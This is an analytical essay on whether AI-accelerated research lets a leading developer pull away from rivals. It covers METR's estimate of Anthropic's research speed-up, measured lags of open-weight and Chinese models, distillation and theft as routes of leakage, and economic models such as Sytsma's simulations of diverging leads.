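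People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that AI tools actually made experienced programmers less productive. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence about risk, citing its sample size, question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

The median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices in August, and $2,400 by the November report. Researchers were also running a record number of experiments each, but OpenAI points out that its supply of chips had grown too. If a company buys four times as much AI labor and does more research, some of the gain comes from its budget rather than from better AI.

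### Faster overall progress

The best measurement of overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast.

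METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.8. That is close to Redwood's 1.75, although both figures are rough.

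This puts Anthropic near the doubling it treats as a warning threshold. In August, it said in the public version of its risk report that it was still short of the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company found it plausible in the private version that it had passed the threshold, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the mid-July models may already have crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has crossed it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

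Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR compared only two periods, which is enough to show that progress sped up once. To see compounding, we would need at least a third period in which the same amount of improvement in AI produced a larger gain in research than before. Cunningham and colleagues' model also predicts roughly a doubling for a loop well below the threshold.

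METR looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would stop the acceleration within the next year. This is evidence against an imminent shortage of chips or ideas, but outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Is the leader speeding up more than its rivals?

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows useful things its rivals don't. It is much harder to establish whether its research is also speeding up more than theirs.

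When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic has sped up more than other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two others: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Growth rates on the public index also suggest a difference. Epoch AI found that the best models from any company had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while scaling01 put Anthropic's recent pace at 25. However, the two figures cover different periods, and a company that starts from behind can gain faster than the frontier for a while without doing faster research.

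There are reasons to expect rivals to get similar speed-ups. OpenAI's researchers also use agents all day, and any company can use the models its rivals release, if the terms allow it. The leader's main advantage is early or exclusive access to its own best model, as Anthropic has with Model 2. Companies may also differ in computing power.

Even a real difference of this size would build a lead slowly. Suppose AI made the leader's research 1.8 times as fast as normal and the follower's 1.4 times as fast. Each year the leader would gain 0.4 years of normal progress on the follower, which the follower could cover in about three and a half months at its own pace. The lead would grow by years only if the gap between their speed-ups became much wider than anyone has yet measured.

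## How fast do AI leads leak?

A leader whose research runs faster than its rivals' will still lose ground if its methods keep reaching them. Nobody can count the ideas that leak from one AI company to another, so analysts measure how long followers take to match the leaders' released models. In most of these comparisons, the followers' models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them, while the leaders' models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through a service the developer controls. Most estimates of the lag fall between two and ten months.

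### Three months or eight?

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months on its general capability index, the one scaling01 used. The gap was about 7 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. The lag is longer in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of such findings, put it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The best open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

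The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also looked at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as four-month-old closed models on the short tasks and as well as a nearly seven-month-old one on the networks. The institute therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

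CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares countries instead. In May 2026 it judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using an index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the open-weight model with the highest score was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American model had first reached that score 93 days earlier.

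| Published | Source | Follower | Tested on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | General index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Chinese models | 16 benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | General index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
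| December 2026 | Raschka | Open-weight models | General index | 3 months |

Some rows compare countries and others compare open models with closed ones, but the best open models and the best Chinese models are usually the same, so this difference matters much less than the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has at least four different lags, depending on the test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as American models that were two months old. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, it matched a five-month-old model. On the institute's best-known simulated network, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that hadn't been the best at hacking even when it was new. On CAISI's tests, it was eight months behind.

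CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and the list included two private tests that developers could not have trained on. V4 Pro scored 97% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 46% against 79% on a private set of abstract puzzles, and 44% against 78% on a private programming test. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, and those who are behind have an obvious reason to do so. The longer estimates of the lag are therefore probably more accurate for general ability.

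The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. It was 93 days behind by December 3 only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag is shortest on the day the follower releases its model, so the average over the year is longer than a release-day figure.

### The newest estimates for China

Sources disagree most about how close Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came to the leading American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in tests of front-end coding. American officials had previously taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote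 that China had caught up. But scaling01 calculated that K3 was still about five months behind on Epoch's index, and Raschka estimates the lag at 95 days.

More recent estimates still differ. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

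Other reports give the gap as a percentage of the score. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that it averaged 10 to 15% over a year and fell to 6% in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% by October. These percentages are a poor measure of how far one side trails the other in time. When two students both approach full marks on a test, the difference between their scores shrinks even if one always reaches each score six months after the other.

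The evidence suggests that China's best released models are three to nine months behind America's. The low estimates come from general benchmarks, and the high ones come from private tests and judgment.

### Have lags grown as research has sped up?

There is no clear sign that the lags have grown. Epoch's figure for the general lag rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while UK AISI's figure for hacking fell. Raschka gives lags at release on a single index: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1, so the answer also depends on which follower one picks. A handful of models is too few to establish a trend, but these lags don't appear to be growing steadily.

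A capability lead can grow even when the lag in months stays the same, as Kokotajlo's correction predicts. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, a developer four months behind the company now trails it by about as much progress as one eight months behind used to.

It is also too early to rule out longer leads. Today's lag measures how long it took to match a model that came out months ago, and METR's doubling covers only the period since October 2025. If the speed-up has made the latest models harder to match, nobody will see it in the lags until well into 2027.

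### What leakage is worth to a follower with fewer chips

Knowledge can reach a follower through published hints, staff moves, theft and distillation, and a follower can also make the same discovery itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay by Anson Ho, estimates how much most of these help a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power. That ratio is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Ho asks whether each route helps the follower more than the leader, because if both become more efficient by the same factor, the gap between them doesn't change.

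Ho thinks companies with fewer chips are more likely to trail the leaders in independent discovery than to outpace them. A shortage of chips does push companies to find efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But researchers need chips to check whether an idea works at large scale, and some ideas help larger models more. Leading companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

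Copying is only slightly better at helping followers catch up. Researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct methods from what a rival has published. News that something is possible also prompts others to try it, as it did in the Cold War. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But leaders copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models. Staff also move in both directions, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Even a follower that learned a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to do their own research despite what they learn from others.

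Distillation is the only one of the three that clearly favors the follower. Ho guesses that it makes a follower's computing power go several times further, enough to narrow a tenfold gap considerably but not to close it. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the saving was more than a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark but only severalfold on a science benchmark. Across more benchmarks, the open model Olmo 3 beat its competitors with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distill R1, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

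Distillation has limits, though. Much smaller models cannot learn everything the larger models they are trained on can do, and distilled models may do worse outside the benchmarks their makers had in mind. Strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale training by trial and error, which a follower has to do for itself. Ho also notes that leading companies could keep their strongest models to themselves, as a hidden leader would.

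Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is now a political dispute. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training on the results (Fudan University, 2026). A White House memorandum in April took up the complaint but argued that the resulting models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and cites the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

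Ho's essay leaves out theft, which could matter more than everything else combined. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing models or algorithmic secrets, or through distillation. Parrack adds that the leading companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state. We can't infer from the measured lags how much theft is happening, because a company that trained on stolen secrets would just look like a good follower.

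### How chips and leaks add up to a lag

We can check Ho's estimate against the measured lags with crude arithmetic. At the growth rates given earlier, about 3.3-fold a year for chips and threefold for algorithms, the leader's effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. A follower with a tenth of the chips and equally good algorithms is therefore a year behind. If distillation lets the follower get three to five times as much out of its chips, the lag falls to between 3.5 and 6.5 months.

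That fits the measurements well, and it would mean that cutting off distillation could double or triple the lag. But the fit depends on which computing gap we use. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China in total, but that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. By the same arithmetic, a 3.5-fold gap produces a lag of six and a half months without any distillation. So we can't tell from the lags alone how much followers depend on access to American models.

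Chips also affect how fast each side does research. Parrack guesses that if two companies have equally good models, the one with 3.5 times as much computing power does research about 1.9 times as fast, because research speed rises less than proportionally with computing power.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known recent case of a company trying to protect a method is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in preview on September 12, 2024. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and published the graph mentioned earlier, but it did not publish the details of the training or the size of the model. It also showed users only a summary of the model's raw reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Rivals knew that the approach worked and could use the model, but they could not train directly on its raw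 reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the training, which made a method that OpenAI had kept private available to everyone. OpenAI soon said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, so the published hints about o1 may not fully explain R1.

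The 130-day figure could be too high or too low. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released on December 17, five weeks before R1. But on Epoch AI's October 2025 index, even the improved R1 of May 2025 scored 139.6, just below that version of o1 at 140.6. By that measure, DeepSeek was more than five months behind.

All these figures count from a model's release. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q*, which later reporting identified as a forerunner of o1. If so, OpenAI's lead in the method lasted at least 14 months. The first ten passed before any rival could use the model, so counting from release leaves out most of the lead.

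### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to a withheld model. Anthropic's staff used it for six weeks before its announcement on April 7, 2026. Anthropic considered its hacking ability too dangerous for a general release and gave access only to selected organizations, as part of an effort costing more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that skeptics soon pointed to GPT-5.5, which was on par with Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks.

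OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after the announcement. In UK AISI's test "The Last Ones", a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, making it the second model to do so, after Mythos Preview. On Epoch's general index, GPT-5.5 scored 158 and its Pro version 159, against about 161 for Mythos Preview, a difference well within the margin of error.

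Sixteen days is too short to copy a model and train another, so OpenAI must have been close already, and the restriction on access could not have stopped it. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5 in that round. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second, harder network. OpenAI had therefore matched the announced model within weeks, but not the one Anthropic had by then.

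Open-weight models took longer, and how much longer depends on the skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. So three and a half months later, an open-weight model sometimes showed a capability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release. But K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a test of 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

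The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. If the models K3 learned from refuse to write exploits for ordinary customers, K3 would have had few such answers to copy.

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks so that security partners could test the model, so followers have begun to restrict access too. Epoch puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. If that lag is counted from the launch, GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. If it is counted from October, GLM-5.3 is at about the level of Mythos Preview at most.

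Open-weight models probably caught up with Mythos Preview in general ability by early November. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscores Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview that Anthropic released publicly in June. If Fable 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, open-weight models took at most seven months to catch up, counting from Mythos Preview's announcement, or a little over eight, counting from its first internal use. In July, scaling01 had forecast 8.6 months from the announcement.

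This case tests restricted access rather than concealment, because rivals knew what Mythos Preview could do from the day it was announced. Only 16 days later, they had a comparable public model to learn from, GPT-5.5. A leader that told nobody about its model would also have kept rivals from knowing what it could do, but GPT-5.5 would still have come out when it did.

### The models nobody can compare

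Lags are measured between released models, but a leading company's strongest model is often unreleased. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores earlier with private models. Accounting for this can change the estimated lag substantially. In an online exchange, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one commenter put the gap at under two months because Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, outscored Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Another replied that the true gap was about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

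The published lags leave out private models such as Anthropic's Model 2. Followers have unreleased models too, but they have more reason to release them quickly, because a model that is already behind loses value fast. The lags are therefore more likely to understate the leaders' advantage than to overstate it.

A follower would probably take longer to match a hidden model than the three to nine months it takes to match a released one. Rivals can't distill a hidden model or test their own work against it, and they may not know what to aim for. They can still catch up through theft, staff moves and independent discovery. Ho adds that leaders can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 he thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

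The main exception is when the leader has close competitors. If Anthropic hid everything and OpenAI released a model nearly as good two weeks later, Chinese companies could distill OpenAI's model instead. They would trail Anthropic by their usual lag behind OpenAI plus OpenAI's short lag behind Anthropic. One company's secrecy cuts off distillation only if every other company near the frontier is secretive too, or if the leader is so far ahead that its rivals' models are poor substitutes.

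### How far would rivals get on their own?

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (December 2026) argue that the current lag is a poor guide to policy. They want American companies to slow down to make time for safety work, and ask how the gap would change if that happened. They divide the abilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in Chinese research.

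If the leader slows down, a follower that mostly copies, like the one in Gan's model, will slow down too, while one that mostly does its own research will keep advancing, even though both could be six months behind today. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and seems easier to stop than the other routes.

The same division applies to a secret lead, although secrecy affects only some of the items. A company that hides its best model stops rivals from distilling it or using it for research, but not from getting smuggled chips or buying training environments from outside suppliers that sell to anyone. Spies and departing employees remain a danger, perhaps a greater one, because a hidden model is more worth stealing.

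Nobody has measured the two parts. Gan's figure of 81% for learning from the leader came from a scenario. Ho's estimate that distillation lets a follower get several times as much out of its chips is better grounded, but Ho himself calls the evidence shoddy. Parrack's comparison of leading companies is consistent with distillation mattering very little.

The crackdown that Ahmed describes may provide a better answer. If American companies manage to block distillation and the lag on private tests grows well past nine months, that would suggest followers were relying heavily on distillation. But tighter export controls could lengthen the lag at the same time, and the two effects will be hard to separate.

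## Economic models of when a leader pulls away

Compounding widens a leader's capability lead and leakage narrows it, so forecasters have to weigh the two. Economists have modeled both effects since the 1960s, mostly for countries that import technology and companies that race to invent it. Their models show what makes a gap close, settle at a fixed size or keep growing.

### Followers who copy

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, argued that education helps an economy grow because educated people adopt new techniques sooner. In the simpler of their two models, a follower stays a fixed number of years behind the best available technology, like the second car on Kokotajlo's on-ramp. They thought this was unrealistic because people adopt a technique faster when they have more to gain from it, so in their other model the follower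 closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each year.

Suppose that share is 10%. If the best technology improves by 2% a year, the leader ends up 20% better than the follower, a lag of about nine years. If it improves by 20% a year, the leader ends up three times as good, with a lag of only five and a half years. Faster progress increases the capability lead but shortens the lag, much as in Kokotajlo's correction. At either pace, the follower eventually improves as fast as the leader.

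*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) explains that followers grow faster than leaders because copying is, at least for a while, cheaper than inventing. As a follower closes the gap, it runs out of easy things to copy, so copying gets more expensive and the follower's growth slows.

A small change to these models lets a follower fall behind for good. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) assumes that a country far behind the leader has trouble using the leader's technology. This limits how much copying can add to the country's growth rate, however much there is to copy. If the leader's inventions extend its lead each year by more than copying can make up, the gap grows forever. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated from data on 84 countries that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the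 United States in productivity. Twenty-seven countries had less, and 22 of those fell further behind over the next 35 years. The threshold was estimated from the same data, so this result supports the model less strongly than it might seem to.

### Leaders who race harder

In those models the leader does nothing about the follower. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) let two competing companies choose how hard to work, and asked whether the one ahead would work harder. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the companies' combined payoff. A monopolist usually earns more than two evenly matched rivals together, so the leader often has more to gain from pulling away than the follower has from catching up. But effort is costly, and in some cases the follower worked harder even though every other effect favored the leader.

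Economists call a leader's tendency to extend its lead *increasing dominance*. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) found that this can happen even if both sides spend the same amount and their combined payoff never changes. A follower that pursues the same line of research as the leader succeeds and fails along with it, so it never catches up. It therefore gambles on a different line, even a slightly less promising one, and on average falls further behind. Cabral compares this to a two-boat yacht race, in which the leading boat copies the other's moves to protect its lead.

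Cabral also conjectured that the leader would gain a further advantage if it could see the follower's choice before making its own. A secret AI project would be in roughly that position, since it could read its rivals' papers and test their models while they knew nothing about its work. But the result holds only if the two lines of research are almost equally promising, and Cabral doubted that it would carry over simply to races with more than two competitors, such as the one in AI.

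### Three gaps that feed each other

One discovery doesn't speed up the next in any of these races. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, adds that possibility. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The lead is in wealth and productivity, and doesn't require the military or political dominance that Bostrom's similar term does.

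The model follows two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them:

- The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is.
- The deployment gap is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
- The hardware gap is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centers and power.

Better technology encourages wider use, and the leader learns from that use how to improve the technology. Better technology and wider use also raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware. The amount of hardware limits how widely the leader can use AI. A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories, mainly affects how quickly better AI turns into higher income.

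The equation for the technology gap puts compounding and leakage together:

yearly change in *x* = *φ* + *λx* + *βz*

Here *x* is the technology gap and *z* is the deployment gap. The head start, *φ*, is a boost that fades, and *β* is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely. The important term is *λ*, the self-feedback, which is compounding minus leakage. If *λ* is negative, leakage is stronger and the gap tends to close. If *λ* is positive, compounding is stronger and the gap adds to its own growth. If nothing else affected the gap, it would halve in five years at *λ* = −0.14 and double in five years at *λ* = +0.14.

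Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between the two sides. If the leader's AI starts out twice as good as the other side's, it is 4 times as good after the gap doubles once, 16 times as good after it doubles twice, and 256 times as good after it doubles three times.

A leader can also pull away when *λ* is negative. In one of Sytsma's examples, the technology and deployment gaps would each halve every three and a half years on their own. But wider use improves the technology so much, and better technology spreads so readily, that both gaps grow. With plenty of hardware, this happens when the product of the strengths of these two effects exceeds the product of the two decay rates (0.81 and 0.04 in the example). When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away if it reinvests enough of its income in more hardware.

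### Where the 0.5 comes from

Nobody has measured *λ* for AI, so Sytsma considers values from −0.30 to 0.50. The lower end draws on estimates of how fast ordinary research loses its value, typically about 15% a year. The upper end comes from a short calculation that starts with Eth and Davidson's estimates of software progress:

1. AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms.
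2. Automation makes the leader's research four times as fast. This adds three times the normal pace, or 4.2 a year.
3. Half of this progress counts toward the technology gap, which leaves 2.1.
4. A quarter of that persists after the follower has copied what it can. This leaves 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

At 0.5 a year, the gap doubles in 1.4 years.

Only the quarter, the share of extra progress assumed to persist, accounts for leakage in this calculation, and Sytsma offers no evidence for it. If a tenth persisted, the result would be 0.21 and the gap would take 3.3 years to double. If half persisted, it would double in eight months. Sytsma supports the other fraction, the share of software progress that matters to an economy, only indirectly, by citing estimates of a different quantity, the share of AI progress that comes from software (40 to 60%). The fourfold speed-up is also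 well above anything companies have achieved. With the factor of about 1.8 implied by METR's study of Anthropic, and the quarter unchanged, the calculation gives 0.14 and a doubling time of five years.

A more basic problem is how the model uses the result. The calculation shows that a leader whose research runs at a constant four times the normal pace adds the same amount, about 0.5, to the logarithmic gap every year. But the model uses 0.5 as a multiplier on the gap, so the yearly gain increases as the gap does. This table compares the two growth patterns for a leader whose AI starts out twice as good as the follower's, ignoring deployment.

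| Years | Leader's advantage if the gap grows by 0.5 a year | Leader's advantage if the gap grows by 0.5 times its size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 3 | 9 times | 22 times |
| 5 | 24 times | 4,600 times |

For small leads, the multiplier instead understates how much the lead would grow. A leader 10% ahead would be 17% ahead after a year in the model, but 81% ahead if its research had the constant advantage that Sytsma calculated. The multiplier makes sense only if the leader's speed-up keeps rising as its lead grows, which may happen but doesn't follow from a fourfold speed-up.

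No real process could follow the multiplier for long. At 0.5, a 10% lead would grow within 20 years to a ratio more than 900 digits long. Sytsma describes the equations as an approximation around a starting point and says the true feedback probably strengthens or weakens as the gap changes.

### 4,000 simulated races

Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half. The table averages the two.

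| Head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs, whatever the head start. A longer head start mostly turned moderate gaps into extreme ones. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold income gap, 96% had a positive *λ*, which Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Almost all the other runs depended on reinvesting income in hardware, and they took longer. Only two reached the gap through the loop between technology and deployment alone.

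"Gap grows" covers a wide range of outcomes. In the middle column, the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years, which few people would call dominance even if the gap was still growing.

### How much the inputs decide

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for *λ*, so they are not probabilities that a leader will pull away. A positive *λ* always makes the gap grow in this model, and Sytsma drew *λ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made five-eighths of the runs diverge. The other feedback loops account for another sixth or so of the runs.

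The result depends heavily on the range chosen. Using METR's 1.8 instead of the fourfold speed-up would give a range from −0.30 to 0.14, only 32% of which is positive. The lower end could also be lower. Gan's scenario-based leakage rate, a tenth of the gap each month, is roughly 1.2 a year, four times Sytsma's strongest rate, and AI companies can plausibly copy each other faster than whole economies do. With a range from −1.2 to 0.50, 29% of the draws would be positive.

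The 96% figure also needs care because Sytsma counts an intelligence explosion whenever *λ* is above zero, even if it is only 0.01 and deployment or hardware contributed most to the gap. Still, the sign of *λ* clearly matters a lot to severity. Nearly four-fifths of the runs with a positive *λ* ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the rest.

The finding about head starts follows almost automatically from the equations. Whether a gap grows depends on the strength of the feedback, not the size of the gap, so a longer head start can make the outcome more extreme but can hardly change its direction. A 24-month head start is a period in which the leader gets extra help, which is different from a two-year lag. At the strongest setting, the leader's technology would be about seven times as good by the end of that period.

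Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The most effective response was to restrict the leader's access to chips and supply chains. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases with a negative *λ* but in only 12% of those with a positive one. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. The strongest restrictions reduce *λ* by only 0.06, which is too little to make it negative over most of the positive range. A follower that could steal much more of the leader's work might do better.

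### Does leakage keep up with a growing lead?

Sytsma assumes that leakage rises in proportion to the logarithmic gap. The older models of copying imply other patterns, which can reverse the outcome even if leakage is just as strong when the gap is small.

Suppose compounding widens a gap of *x* by 0.5*x* a year, and let *c* be the strength of leakage. Each year, leakage narrows the gap by *cx* in Sytsma's model, by *c*(*e*^*x* − 1) in Nelson and Phelps', and by *c*(1 − *e*^(−*x*)) in Benhabib and Spiegel's. As the gap grows, the Nelson and Phelps term rises ever more steeply, while the Benhabib and Spiegel term levels off at *c*. For a small gap, all three terms are close to *cx*.

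| Leakage as the gap grows | Weak leakage (*c* = 0.1) | Strong leakage (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion (Sytsma) | Gap grows without limit | Gap closes |
| Rises ever more steeply (Nelson and Phelps) | Gap grows until the leader is 14 times as good | Gap closes |
| Levels off (Benhabib and Spiegel) | Gap grows without limit | Gap closes if the leader is less than 5 times as good, and otherwise grows |

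In the last case, whether the lead grows depends on its size. A leader that is three times as good will lose its lead, while one that is six times as good will keep pulling away. A head start could therefore determine the outcome, contrary to what Sytsma's simulations suggest. By contrast, if a larger lead makes copying much more rewarding, even a compounding lead eventually stops growing. Sytsma also makes this point, noting that the gap would then be very large but finite.

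Which pattern fits AI depends on how the knowledge gets out. If followers have to reconstruct the leader's methods, leakage probably levels off as the gap grows, because a follower far behind may lack the chips or skills to use them. Leakage through distillation might rise with the gap for a time, because followers can learn more from a better model, but distillation requires access to that model. Theft fits none of the three patterns, because a follower that steals the leader's best model closes most of the gap at once, however large it was.

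### Income, time and secrecy

A gap that widens in Sytsma's sense can still be a constant lag in time, as in Kokotajlo's correction. If the leader's growth rate doubles every 1.4 years and the follower repeats its path six months later, the logarithmic gap also doubles every 1.4 years, as it does when *λ* is 0.5. The model tracks only the gaps between the two sides, not how fast each is advancing, so it can't be used to work out how long the follower would take to catch up. It therefore supports the claim that a lead can grow in capability, but has little bearing on whether the lead would grow when measured in time.

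The model also describes whole economies. Its hundredfold gap is in national income, and a leader can have far better AI for years before its income reflects it. Sytsma assumes that AI can already do any work a person can, that it does what its operators want, and that the strength of each feedback stays constant for 20 years. A secret lead in AI research could begin and end before the first assumption holds.

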